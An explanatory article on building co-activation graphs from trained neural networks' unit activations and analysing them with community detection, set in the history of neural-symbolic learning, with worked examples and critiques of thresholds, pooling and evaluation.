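# Extracting knowledge from deep neural networks with graphs, and its relation to neural-symbolic learning

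## What knowledge extraction from a trained network means

Knowledge extraction turns what a trained neural network has learned into statements that people can read and check. A network learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until its answers are mostly right. Training produces only these numbers, so even a network that sorts pictures of clothes very well contains no readable statements about coats.

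One group of methods derives such sentences from a graph, a set of points (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Researchers run the trained network on many inputs, record which of its internal parts respond together, and draw the parts as nodes and the relations as edges. They can then apply existing algorithms for social or biological networks, and connect the graph to stores of human knowledge that are also graphs. The work belongs to both explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable, and neural-symbolic learning, the older study of systems that combine neural networks with logic and other symbolic knowledge.

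### A clothing classifier and its parts

The running example comes from *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, in which Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) trained a network on MNIST fashion, a public dataset of clothing images with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network assigns each image to one of ten classes, such as shirt, coat, sandal or bag.

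The network consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In this classifier the first three layers are convolutional. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the picture. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. The network then applies another function to each sum, typically one that sets negative values to zero, and the results form a new picture called a feature map. Filters in the next layer slide over the previous layer's feature maps. Layers near the input tend to detect dots and lines, while those near the output detect complex shapes and whole objects.

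Two fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. In this report, a "unit" is either one neuron or one filter of a convolutional layer. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A filter outputs many numbers, one for each region of the picture, so Horta and colleagues use their average as its activation. The last layer has ten units, one for each output class, and these are the only units whose meaning is known in advance. The network's answer is the class whose unit has the highest activation.

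Horta and colleagues report an accuracy above 97% for this network. They could have looked for a better design, but they also wanted some mistakes to analyse.

### What counts as an extracted statement

Sebastian Bader and Pascal Hitzler write in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* that the knowledge a network acquires in training lies in its architecture and connection weights, and that nobody can directly analyse, reuse or improve it in that form.

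Suppose the clothing classifier often mistakes shirts for coats. The cause is somewhere in the weights, and an extracted statement about it might be "the classes shirt and coat depend on many of the same units". Another statement might group sandals with ankle boots, which a person would call footwear. A third might be a rule such as "if these two units are active and that one is not, the answer is sandal". Other researchers can test all three statements against the network and could find any of them wrong.

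All three statements describe the network, and only indirectly describe clothes. If the classifier has learned to treat bags as a kind of shirt, a faithful extraction will contain that error, and finding it may be the purpose of the extraction.

In *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (1994), Jude Shavlik, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, gave several reasons for extracting knowledge from trained networks that still hold. He wanted to understand what the "black box" had learned, make any scientific discovery in it explicit, have trained systems explain their future decisions, and pass the results of learning to other programs, such as a planner. The last purpose requires more than human readability, since a planner must be able to compute with the extracted statements.

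Explicit statements can still be hard to understand if there are too many of them. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) includes the objection that a large knowledge base may be no easier to explain than a large network. Ten thousand correct rules about clothing would be explicit and checkable, but almost nobody would read them. An extraction method therefore has to produce a compact result as well as a correct one, and making the result more compact tends to make it less accurate.

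### One decision or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns a single decision, such as why the network called a particular shirt a coat. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as which classes it treats as similar or which units it relies on for footwear in general.

The best-known local explanation for images is the saliency map, which marks the parts of one input image that most affected one output of the network. If the network misclassifies an image of a shirt, for example, the map might mark the collar and the left sleeve.

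Highlighting this evidence does not show how the network used it. In *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability* (2023), Alessandra Mileo, a researcher at Dublin City University and Horta's doctoral supervisor, gives the example of a dog image that a network mislabels because of the highlighted paw. The highlighting does not settle whether the paw's shape, its colour or the area around it mattered. A person also has to interpret each map, and the clothing test set alone would yield 10,000 of them.

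Graph methods start with a global explanation. Their edges summarise how units behave over a whole set of images, and a researcher who wants to explain the network's decision about one image has to add that image to the graph afterwards. Both kinds of explanation are post hoc, meaning they describe the network as trained, without changing its design to make it easier to interpret.

### The neural-symbolic cycle

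Researchers have wanted to translate between networks and symbols since the first work on neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that for every finite state machine, an abstract device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input, there is a network of simple on-off units with the same behaviour. They also proved that every such network has an equivalent finite state machine. These networks therefore always have a symbolic description, but it can be very large. Bader and Hitzler note that *n* on-off units can be in 2ⁿ different states, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred units.

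The question became practical in the late 1980s, after the training method backpropagation had made networks useful. In 1988, Gallant proposed that networks could serve as the knowledge bases of expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from stored knowledge, and that machine learning could build these networks from examples. Gallant, Saito and Nakano, and later Fu published early algorithms for extracting rules from networks. These algorithms wrote a rule for each combination of inputs that could activate a unit, so the number of rules could grow exponentially with the number of weights.

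In the early 1990s Towell and Shavlik joined insertion, training and extraction into what they called a three-link chain. Their system, KBANN, begins with a "domain theory", a set of rules about the task that may be incomplete or partly wrong. Shavlik's small illustration has three rules:

- *a* holds if *b* and *c* hold
- *b* holds if *d*, *e* and *f* hold
- *c* holds if *f* and *g* hold

KBANN makes a unit for each letter and links the units as the rules link the letters. It sets the weights on those links so that the unit for *a* is highly active only when the rules support concluding *a*. It also adds links with a weight of zero, including links from an input *h* that no rule mentions. KBANN then trains the network on examples in the ordinary way. If the data show that *h* matters, training raises the weights on its links, and the rules extracted from the trained network will include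 *h*.

Symbolic programs can also correct rules, without using a network. But in experiments from 1992, Towell found that KBANN improved a domain theory more than purely symbolic systems did, even when he compared the rules extracted from the network with the rules those systems produced. Shavlik cited this result to justify using a network, but added that it might be specific to the problems Towell had tried. The networks were good at discarding irrelevant parts of a theory, but less good when the theory had left a lot out.

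This loop, in which symbolic knowledge goes into a network, the network learns from data, and revised knowledge comes out, is the neural-symbolic cycle. Later writers divide it differently. The survey *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) counts running the network as a step of its own, since running it is how the system reasons. Mileo has five phases:

1. extract knowledge from a trained network
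2. validate it against common sense and domain knowledge
3. generate explanations for human experts
4. map the experts' feedback into the validated knowledge
5. inject some of that knowledge into a new, untrained network

Most studies cover only part of the loop. The clothing experiment, for example, skips rule insertion and begins with extraction, using a network that learned only from images and class labels.

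Extraction also depends on an assumption, which *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) makes explicit. If a network has learned a valid, general interpretation of its data, and that interpretation has a logical structure, then it is reasonable to suppose that the network has learned the structure too. Both conditions can fail. For example, a clothing classifier might recognise sandals mainly by the amount of empty background around them. A researcher could usefully extract that fact, but it would not be knowledge about sandals.

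Another difficulty is that none of the clothing classifier's units has a name, apart from the ten output classes, and there is no original set of rules to compare with. In KBANN, every unit that comes from a rule starts with a name. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged how much this helped, and they thought rule extraction extremely difficult for a network of arbitrary design, such as the clothing classifier.

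### Why graphs

A researcher can analyse a graph before anything in it has been named. Its edges may be directed or undirected, and they may carry numerical weights that show the strength of each relation. Vitor Horta, who developed the approach in a doctoral thesis at Dublin City University, chose graphs because many well-understood graph methods exist for analysing complex systems and because people often already store background knowledge as graphs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis* (Horta, 2023) took the method itself from neuroscience.

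Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because the brain has many connected parts and no labels on them. One of their tools is the functional brain graph, whose nodes are brain regions. *The use of functional and effective connectivity techniques* defines its edges as correlations between the activity of two regions over time. According to the review *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain*, Dodel and colleagues were probably the first to build such a graph from functional MRI, which follows brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They computed the correlation between every pair of recordings, drew an edge wherever it passed a threshold, and found clusters of areas that worked together while people tapped their fingers. Eguiluz and colleagues then studied seven people on three tapping tasks. They found that the graphs' clustering coefficient, which measures how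 often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other, was four times that of a random network.

Neuroscientists look in these graphs for modules, which are groups of nodes densely connected to each other, and for hubs, which are nodes with a central role, as *A Tri-network Model of Human Semantic Processing* explains. The same method applies almost unchanged to a trained network, with units in place of brain regions and a series of test images in place of the moments in the scanner. Horta calls the resulting graph a co-activation graph. The method is not specific to image filters, and Monnier Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*, have since built such graphs for Transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

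The method has the same weaknesses when applied to trained networks as it does in brain imaging. Dodel and colleagues warned that the choice of threshold significantly influenced their results. *Functional Neuroimaging in Traumatic Brain Injury* notes that how to define the edges reliably is still an open research question in brain imaging. A correlation between two units, like one between two brain regions, does not establish that either influences the other.

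The analogy is also imperfect because the computer scientist has more information. A brain scan gives an indirect, noisy signal, and the wiring underneath is mostly unknown, whereas the wiring of an artificial network is known completely. The network is already a graph, with units as nodes and weighted connections as edges, so it may seem odd to compute correlations at all.

Horta replies that the shape of that graph would keep graph algorithms from finding anything meaningful. A network's computational graph, which its arithmetic follows, is layered and acyclic, so connections run only from each layer to later ones. The problem is clear for some algorithms. In a fully connected layer every unit has the same number of connections, so counting them measures only the width of the neighbouring layers. Two units in the same layer have no edge between them, even if they behave alike. The argument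 is weaker for other methods. Tracing paths from input to output works on a layered graph, and the connections differ in weight even where units have the same number of them. Horta's argument is best taken as a reason why community detection and centrality, the counterparts of modules and hubs, need a different graph.

His other reason is that background knowledge is often in graph form, which matters once the analysis is done. A knowledge graph stores statements about named things as nodes joined by labelled relations, such as "ankle boot – is worn on – foot". A taxonomy is a simpler hierarchy in which each class is a kind of the class above it, so an ankle boot is a kind of boot, and a boot is a kind of footwear. The edges in these graphs have names, whereas an edge in a co-activation graph has only a number. But the two kinds of graph can share nodes. The output class "ankle boot" is both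 a unit in the network and an entry in a taxonomy, so a researcher can use it to move between the two. How far shared nodes can help connect deep learning with knowledge graphs is still an open question. In July 2025, 34 experts met at the Dagstuhl seminar *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* to examine the gap between the two fields.

### The steps of the task

For the clothing classifier, the work from network to checked statement runs as follows.

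1. Build the graph. Run the network on a set of images, record the activation of every unit, and join two units when their activations rise and fall together. Another construction, for a single input, estimates how much each part contributed to later parts.
2. Read the graph. Look for groups of units and classes that belong together and for units with a central position, then switch units off to see whether the network depended on them.
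3. Name the parts. Use the output classes, a taxonomy or a knowledge graph to attach human terms to groups and units that have none.
4. Turn the result into symbols, which may be a class hierarchy, a sentence about one misread shirt, or a set of logical rules.
5. Check the statements against the network's actual behaviour, and repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about clothes.

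## Building a graph from a network's activations

A co-activation graph has one node for each unit of a trained network, including the units for the output classes. An edge between two nodes means their units tend to have high activations on the same inputs. Unlike the network's own connections, these edges can join any two units, such as a filter in the first layer and the class "sandal", or two filters in the same layer.

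### From activations to edges

Horta and colleagues introduced the graph in exploratory work in 2019 and gave it a formal definition in 2021. It is an undirected graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of units and E is the set of edges. Each edge joins two units vᵢ and vⱼ and carries a weight wᵢⱼ. If S is a set of inputs and A(vᵢ, S) is the list of activations of unit vᵢ, one for each input, the weight is

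wᵢⱼ = Spearman(A(vᵢ, S), A(vⱼ, S))

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values. It ranks the inputs by the activation of one unit, ranks them again by the activation of the other, and compares the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs. For the clothing classifier these were images from the test set.
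2. Run the network on each input and record one activation per unit. For a filter, this means averaging its feature map, a step known as average pooling.
3. Compute Spearman's correlation for every pair of units, whatever layers they are in.
4. Drop every edge whose weight is below a threshold, which Horta and colleagues set at 0.3.

They stored the result in Neo4j, a graph database that lets a researcher look up, for example, the units with the strongest edges to "sandal".

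This example uses three invented units and five inputs so that readers can follow the calculation by hand. The number in parentheses is the input's rank for that unit, from lowest activation to highest.

| Unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (1) | 0.4 (2) | 0.9 (3) | 1.2 (4) | 3.0 (5) |
| B | 0 (1) | 0.2 (3) | 0.1 (2) | 0.6 (4) | 0.7 (5) |
| C | 0.8 (4) | 0.9 (5) | 0.3 (2) | 0.5 (3) | 0.1 (1) |

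When no values tie, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. With five inputs, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20. For A and B, only inputs 2 and 3 swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Σd² is 36 for A and C, which gives −0.8, and 30 for B and C, which gives −0.5.

A threshold of 0.3 keeps the edge between A and B and removes the other two, leaving C with no edges. The graph therefore doesn't show that C tends to be low when A is high, although that relation is almost as strong as the one between A and B.

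### The graph of a larger network

Horta and colleagues also built a graph for MobileNetV2, a deeper image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. This dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The network classified 94.43% of the images correctly.

Horta and colleagues count 19 blocks in MobileNetV2, with a convolutional layer before and after them and a fully connected layer at the end. Each block applies several convolutions in a row, but the researchers recorded only the output of the last one, so the graph has no nodes for the earlier steps.

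The graph has 4,012 nodes, giving 8,046,066 possible pairs, of which 184,144 (about 2.3%) remained as edges after the threshold. That is sparse for a graph of correlations, but the average node still has about 92 neighbours, and the graph has too many edges to read one by one. The edge count also does not show how many of the discarded pairs were weakly related and how many, like A and C, had a strong negative correlation.

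### What each choice costs

The correlation between two units depends on the inputs as well as the network. If the clothing classifier were run only on sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, a unit that separates footwear from other clothes would be active on nearly every image. Small variations in its activation would then determine how the images rank, and the unit could lose edges that it has on the full test set. If a unit gives the same output for every input, its correlation with any other unit is undefined.

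The graph's dependence on the inputs can also be useful. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) apply the method to networks that learn from rewards which actions to choose. They want to explain how safely such a network behaves in specific regions of its environment, so they can use inputs from one region to build a graph for that region.

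Horta and colleagues chose Spearman's correlation because they did not expect the relations between units to be linear. Pearson's correlation, which measures linear relations, is 0.85 for A and B. If A's last activation were 30 instead of 3.0, Pearson's correlation would fall to 0.70. Spearman's would stay at 0.9 because the activations would keep the same order, so the extreme value would not distort the edge.

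Ranking has a less obvious drawback for units that respond to a single class. Suppose a tenth of the images show sandals, and a hidden unit and the "sandal" output both have their highest activations on exactly those images. If the order is otherwise random within each group, Spearman's correlation is only about 0.27, so the threshold would delete the edge even though the unit detects sandals perfectly. A linear correlation could be close to 1. If the hidden unit outputs exactly zero for all other images, they tie and the rank correlation rises to about 0.52. The result therefore depends on whether those outputs are exactly zero, which has little to do with sandals.

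Both correlations can also miss a relation that changes direction. If a fourth unit had activations of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 on the five inputs, its rank correlation with A would be 0, although A's activation is enough to predict the fourth unit's. Mutual information would detect the relation. It measures how much knowing the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is the average of log[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))], where p stands for probability. It is zero only when the two variables are independent.

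In *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019) used mutual information to weight the edges between units in consecutive layers. Like Horta and colleagues, they averaged each filter's map to one number, except at the first layer, where they worked from individual pixels. The pixel calculations took most of the computing time. The time their estimate takes grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of a layer's width. Mutual information has no sign, so the edge between A and C would look much like the edge between A and B.

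There is little evidence that the extra work is worthwhile. Davis and colleagues drew their graphs for networks with one or two layers, trained to classify flowers or banknotes from a few measurements. They also applied the method to a network that reads handwritten digits, and scored how much each input mattered for each class. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distribution of these scores with that of the raw mutual information between inputs and classes. They concluded that their method matched it better than two established methods did, but on the usual reading of the test, theirs matched worst. The test statistic is the largest gap between two distributions, and theirs was 1.0, the maximum, with a p-value of 0.011. For Integrated Gradients, one of the established methods, it was 0.25, with a p-value of 0.996.

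**Pooling.** Averaging a feature map discards the position of each response. Horta defends averaging by arguing that most values in a map are zero anyway and that one number per filter keeps the graph small. But the zeros make the average ambiguous. A 7 by 7 map with a single activation of 4.9 and zeros elsewhere has an average of 0.1, and so does a map with 0.1 everywhere. The first might come from a buckle and the second from a faint texture across the whole shoe.

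Horta and colleagues acknowledge the loss and suggest giving each filter several nodes, one for each region of the picture. This would take much more computation. With sixteen regions, 4,012 nodes would become about 64,000, and the number of pairs would grow from 8 million to about 2 billion.

Each new type of network needs its own way of getting one number per unit, and researchers have since found one for Transformers. Horta expects recurrent networks to be harder, because they read a sequence step by step and carry information forward. A single correlation over all inputs may not capture how their units interact over time, so he suggests using a graph that changes over time.

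Horta removed negative correlations because many graph methods cannot handle them. He wanted to use two of these methods: Louvain, which finds communities, and PageRank, which scores how central a node is. PageRank models a random walk between nodes that is more likely to follow edges with larger weights, so a negative weight could produce a negative probability, which has no meaning.

Negative values are discarded for a practical reason, but this loses considerable information, because a classifier has to rule classes out as well as in. A unit that is active on boots and inactive on sandals may help the network tell the two apart, but it will have no edge to "sandal". Ignoring the minus sign would keep the edge but change what an edge means. A community could then contain a class together with units that are active only when the class is absent.

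Horta and colleagues have no systematic way to set the correlation threshold. They chose 0.3 by trial and error to keep clearly positive correlations without splitting the graph into separate pieces. Horta adds that a higher value disconnected some output classes from the others.

A connected graph is easier to analyse, but its connectedness is not evidence that the edges are meaningful. If "bag" shared hardly any units with the other classes, lowering the threshold to reconnect it would hide that separation. The threshold at which a graph breaks apart should also differ between networks, yet Horta used 0.3 for all of his, from those trained on handwritten digits to those trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Horta and colleagues warn that the threshold can bias the communities and centrality scores, which is a reason to repeat the analysis at several thresholds and compare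 the edges with those expected by chance.

**Missing layers.** Doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Horta left some layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-152, two large image classifiers, out of the graph because he lacked the computing power. Units in those layers cannot appear in any community, and any edges between them and the remaining units are lost. Differences he finds between the graphs of two such networks may therefore come partly from the choice of layers.

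### Explanatory graphs

A co-activation graph treats each filter as one thing, but a filter may respond to several. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, give the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse. Their graph has several nodes for each filter, and each node stands for a "part pattern", a response that keeps turning up at the same part of the object. (Research on language models deals with a similar problem by using features, found by a second trained model, as nodes.)

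An edge in an explanatory graph joins two patterns that occur together in neighbouring layers and records where one usually lies relative to the other. The method learns the graph from the top convolutional layer downwards, without human labels for the parts. Each pattern in a lower layer has edges to 15 patterns in the layer above.

Suppose the upper layer has a pattern for a horse's face and the lower layer has one for its ear. Let μ(face) and μ(ear) be their usual positions. If the face turns up at position p in a new image, the expected position of the ear is

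p + μ(ear) − μ(face)

The method places a normal distribution around this point and combines the predictions from all 15 edges. Activations near the expected position count as the ear, while activations that fit no pattern go into a separate noise category. The method then adjusts the usual positions and the choice of edges to fit the training images better, and repeats the process 20 times. The ear can appear anywhere in the picture, as long as its position relative to the face stays roughly the same.

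Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, compare the graph to a dictionary that reduces hundreds of thousands of activations in a layer to thousands of nodes. Their graph for VGG-16 was still large, with more than 61,000 nodes. It covered four layers of 512 filters each, with 40 patterns per filter in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two.

To test whether a node always marks the same part, Zhang and colleagues measured its distance from the head, back and tail of birds, using positions that people had marked for these parts. They calculated how much these distances varied between images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. For VGG-16, the variation was 0.064 for the graph's nodes and 0.140 for the peaks of whole filters. Three other networks showed a similar improvement. The comparison somewhat favours the graph, because the method selects patterns with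 stable relative positions and the test also measures how stable positions are.

A stronger test was to find an animal's head using the patterns and only three labelled examples. For birds, the average error in normalised distance was 0.086, against 0.233 for the best competing method. On another dataset with six kinds of animal, the average was 0.177 against 0.244, although five of the competing methods were more accurate on cows. These results are good evidence that the nodes carry usable information about parts.

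Zhang and colleagues adapted each network to one kind of animal and built a separate graph for it, without nodes for the output classes. The graph shows, for example, which parts of a horse the network represents and how they are arranged. Unlike a co-activation graph, it does not show which classes the network treats as similar. Horta also objects that edges run only between neighbouring layers, so the graph keeps the layered structure he wanted to avoid.

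### Graphs that contain the inputs

A network's activations on one image form a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Building Graph Representations of Deep Vector Embeddings*, Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017) turned embeddings into a graph with a node for each image and nodes for the network's units. They ran a VGG-16 network, trained on ImageNet, on four other datasets showing indoor scenes, flowers, textures and knots in wood.

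They too average each filter's map to one number. Then they compare each activation with the same unit's activations on the other images. They record 1 if it is more than two standard deviations above the unit's mean, −1 if it is more than two below, and 0 otherwise.

Each unit has two nodes, a positive one for unusually high activation and a negative one for unusually low activation. An image has an edge to the positive node of every unit whose value for that image is 1, and to the negative node of every unit whose value is −1. For example, an image of a sandal could have an edge that represents a unit's unusually low activation.

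The edges between units come from the network's weights rather than its activations. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compare each weight leading into a unit with the average of all the weights into that unit from the previous layer. If a weight is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, they join the two units' positive nodes to each other and their negative nodes to each other. If it is more than 1.5 standard deviations below, they join each unit's positive node to the other's negative node. The graph can therefore express an opposing relation without negative edge weights, which a co-activation graph cannot do.

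A weight is a poor substitute for a measured correlation, though. A large weight from a unit that is rarely active has little effect. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also add up the weights in each filter's small grid, and this sum can be near zero when a filter has strong positive weights on one side and strong negative weights on the other.

The resulting graphs are much larger than the one for CIFAR-10, with 25,000 to 33,000 nodes and 5.6 to 9.7 million edges. The network's 12,416 units account for up to 24,832 of the nodes, and the rest are images.

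Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues grouped images with a community detection algorithm and compared the groups with the datasets' labels. The scores ranged from 0.26 for wood to 0.54 for flowers, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the graph holds some information about what the images show. But they did not run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the original lists of numbers, a comparison they call desirable, so it is unclear whether the graph added anything.

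Horta criticises the part of this graph that concerns hidden units for being layered, acyclic and directed. It is layered, because edges between units join only neighbouring layers, but it is not directed, since Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues list directed edges as future work. For Horta's purposes, their graph lacks edges between units in the same layer or in distant layers, and nodes for the network's output classes. It can represent single images, and Horta later added images to the co-activation graph to explain individual mistakes.

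## Finding groups of neurons and classes

Horta and colleagues divide the nodes of a co-activation graph into communities to make the graph easier to read. A community is a group of nodes with more edge weight among themselves than expected in a random graph. It can contain filters, neurons and output classes together. If "sandal" and "sneaker" are in the same community, the network probably uses many of the same units to recognise both.

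### Modularity

Every division of a graph into communities has a modularity, Q, which compares the edge weight inside the communities with the weight that chance would put there:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/(2m)] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes, with each pair counted in both orders. Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, or 0 if they have no edge. kᵢ is the total weight of node i's edges, and m is the total weight of all edges in the graph. δ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same community and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a community count. The term kᵢkⱼ/(2m) is the expected weight between i and j if the graph were rewired at random with each node's total edge weight unchanged.

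Collecting the terms by community gives a form that is easier to use:

Q = Σ [L/m − (K/2m)²]

Here L is the weight of the edges inside a community, and K is the sum of k over its nodes.

For example, two triangles, *abc* and *def*, joined by a single edge between *c* and *d* form a graph with seven edges, so m is 7. Each triangle has three internal edges, and its nodes have 2, 2 and 3 edges, so K is 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, and Q is about 0.357. Moving *c* into the other triangle's community lowers Q to 0.122. Putting all six nodes in one community gives exactly 0, as it does for any graph.

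### The Louvain algorithm

A computer could score all 203 ways of dividing six nodes into communities, but a graph with thousands of nodes has far too many divisions to score. Horta and colleagues use the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume, Lambiotte and Lefebvre published in 2008. It looks for a good division, with no guarantee of finding the best one, by alternating between two phases.

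1. Every node starts as its own community. The algorithm visits the nodes in turn, calculates how Q would change if the node joined each neighbour's community, and makes the move that raises Q most. It keeps going round until no single move helps.
2. The algorithm then shrinks each community to one node. The weights of the edges between two communities add up to one edge, and the edges inside a community become a loop from the new node to itself. The first phase starts again on this smaller graph.

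The algorithm stops when neither phase raises Q. In the example, if it visits *a* first, joining *b* would raise Q by 0.10 and joining *c* would raise it by 0.08, so *a* joins *b*. Node *c* then joins them. Once each triangle forms a group, the second phase reduces the graph to two nodes. Merging them would lower Q to 0, so the algorithm stops.

Louvain also has a setting called resolution, which controls the size of the communities. The usual formula multiplies the chance term by a factor γ:

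Q = Σ [L/m − γ(K/2m)²]

A higher resolution γ penalizes large communities more, so it gives more and smaller communities. The two triangles merge if γ is below 2/7 (about 0.29) and start to split when γ exceeds about 2.3.

### Communities in the image classifiers

The table lists only the output classes in each community for the clothing network, MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, and a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Semicolons separate the communities. Horta added the untrained network, which has random weights, in his thesis.

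| Network | Resolution | Output classes in each community | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 1.0 | T-shirt/top, pullover, coat, shirt; trouser, dress; sandal, sneaker, bag, ankle boot | above 0.4 |
| Clothing | raised | T-shirt/top, pullover, coat, shirt, trouser, dress; sandal, sneaker, bag, ankle boot | 0.474 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | deer, dog, horse; frog, bird, cat; airplane, ship, truck, automobile | 0.489 |
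| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | deer, dog, horse, frog, bird, cat; airplane, ship, truck, automobile | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-10, untrained | not given | airplane, cat, dog, ship; automobile, bird; deer, frog, horse, truck | 0.22 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 0, 2, 4, 6; 5, 7, 8, 9; 1, 3 | above 0.4 |

The separation of vehicles from animals is the clearest result. A random split of the ten classes into groups of three, three and four would put exactly the four vehicles in the largest group with a probability of 1 in 210. MobileNetV2 was trained only on the ten separate labels, with no "animal" or "vehicle" label, so it must have learned the distinction from the images. The split among the animals is harder to interpret. Deer, dog and horse are all four-legged mammals, but so is the cat, which is in the same community as the frog and bird.

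Louvain can give different results on different runs, so Horta and colleagues ran it ten times on the CIFAR-10 graph. They got the same communities every time. This shows that the algorithm is stable on that graph, but a network trained from other random starting weights might still group the classes differently.

Modularity alone would not have identified the meaningful groupings. The digit communities also score above 0.4, but Horta finds no clear meaning in them. The untrained network scores 0.22, nearly half the trained network's score, although its communities mix animals and vehicles. Some grouping therefore appears without learning, presumably because units that receive similar inputs have correlated activations whatever their weights are. Horta reports only one untrained network, so how much this score varies between sets of random weights is unknown. Training seems to roughly double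 the modularity and produce communities whose classes belong together.

The classes are also a tiny part of each community, since only ten of the CIFAR-10 graph's 4,012 nodes are classes. Horta thinks it is plausible that filters for animal parts are in the animal communities and filters for vehicle parts are in the other, but leaves testing this to future work.

The Louvain algorithm assigns every node to exactly one community, and it puts "bag" with the footwear. When Horta and colleagues drew the graph with a layout program that pulls connected nodes together, "bag" was close to the tops. They suspect that "bag" belongs to both groups and suggest using an algorithm that allows communities to overlap. "Trouser" and "dress" were also near the tops in the drawing, and these did merge with the tops when the resolution changed.

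**The resolution setting.** Horta and colleagues got fewer communities when they raised the resolution to 1.2, whereas the usual formula gives more. They probably used a program that multiplies the observed weights by the setting and leaves the chance term alone, so that 1.2 corresponds to a γ of about 0.83 in the usual formula. Raising the setting also gives fewer communities in Gephi, which they used to draw their graphs, but they do not say whether they ran Louvain there. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the usual convention would have to lower the setting to see the animals merge.

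The identical modularity before and after the merger is odder, because merging two communities leaves Q unchanged only if the weight between them is exactly the weight expected by chance. This is possible here. If the hidden units did not otherwise change communities, the Louvain partitions at the two settings imply that the weight between the two animal communities is 83% to 100% of the chance level. The weight between animals and vehicles must be a smaller fraction of its chance level, since those communities did not merge. Horta and colleagues interpret the merger as a semantic hierarchy, and the order of the mergers supports this. But if the equal scores are correct, the two animal groups are connected no more strongly than expected by chance, though they are less separate from each other than from the vehicles. The equal scores could also be a copying error in the second table.

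### Shared neighbours and confused classes

Horta then asked whether the network confuses classes that are close in the graph. He measured closeness with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of nodes joined to both classes divided by the number joined to at least one. If "shirt" were joined to 40 nodes and "coat" to 50, with 30 nodes shared, the coefficient would be 30/60, or 0.5. For each pair he also counted how often the network mistook either class for the other.

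Across the 45 pairs formed by the ten classes, Spearman's correlation between the Jaccard coefficient and the number of mistakes was 0.6625 for clothes and 0.5042 for digits. Pairs that share more neighbours tend to be confused more often, although plenty of pairs break the pattern. The correlation can't establish Horta and colleagues' stronger claim that classes with many shared units are responsible for most of the mistakes, because it doesn't measure what share of the mistakes those pairs account for or what caused them.

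A confusion matrix shows which classes a network confuses, without correlations, a threshold or a graph. It is a table of counts with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. These counts are not independent of the correlations in the graph. If a network gives the shirt and coat outputs high activations on the same images, it is likely to mistake one for the other, and the same hidden units will correlate with both outputs. Horta built the graphs from test images, and if he counted the mistakes on the same images, the two measures are even less independent.

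The graph could still be useful in two ways. First, it gives a similarity for every pair of classes, while a confusion matrix contains almost no information about pairs that the network rarely mixes up. Both networks are right more than 97% of the time, so each makes fewer than 300 mistakes on 10,000 test images, an average of under seven per pair. Second, the graph identifies the units that two classes share, which a confusion matrix can't do. Horta and colleagues propose retraining those units to separate the two classes better.

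Neither advantage has much evidence yet. A direct test would retrain the units that "shirt" and "coat" share, and check whether the network then confuses the two classes less often than it does after retraining other units. An easier test would compare how well the Jaccard coefficient and the correlation between the two class outputs predict the mistakes. If the correlation predicts them equally well, the hidden units add nothing to the prediction.

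Monnier Weil and colleagues found the same pattern in text classifiers. They built co-activation graphs, whose nodes are the hidden units of the encoder layers, for a small Transformer of their own and for BERT, a pretrained language model. Both are encoder-only networks, used here to classify passages of text. The researchers report clusters of classes with related meanings and a positive correlation between how similar two classes are and how often the networks misclassify one as the other. This is good evidence that the method also works on a very different kind of network and data, but the comparison with a confusion matrix applies here too.

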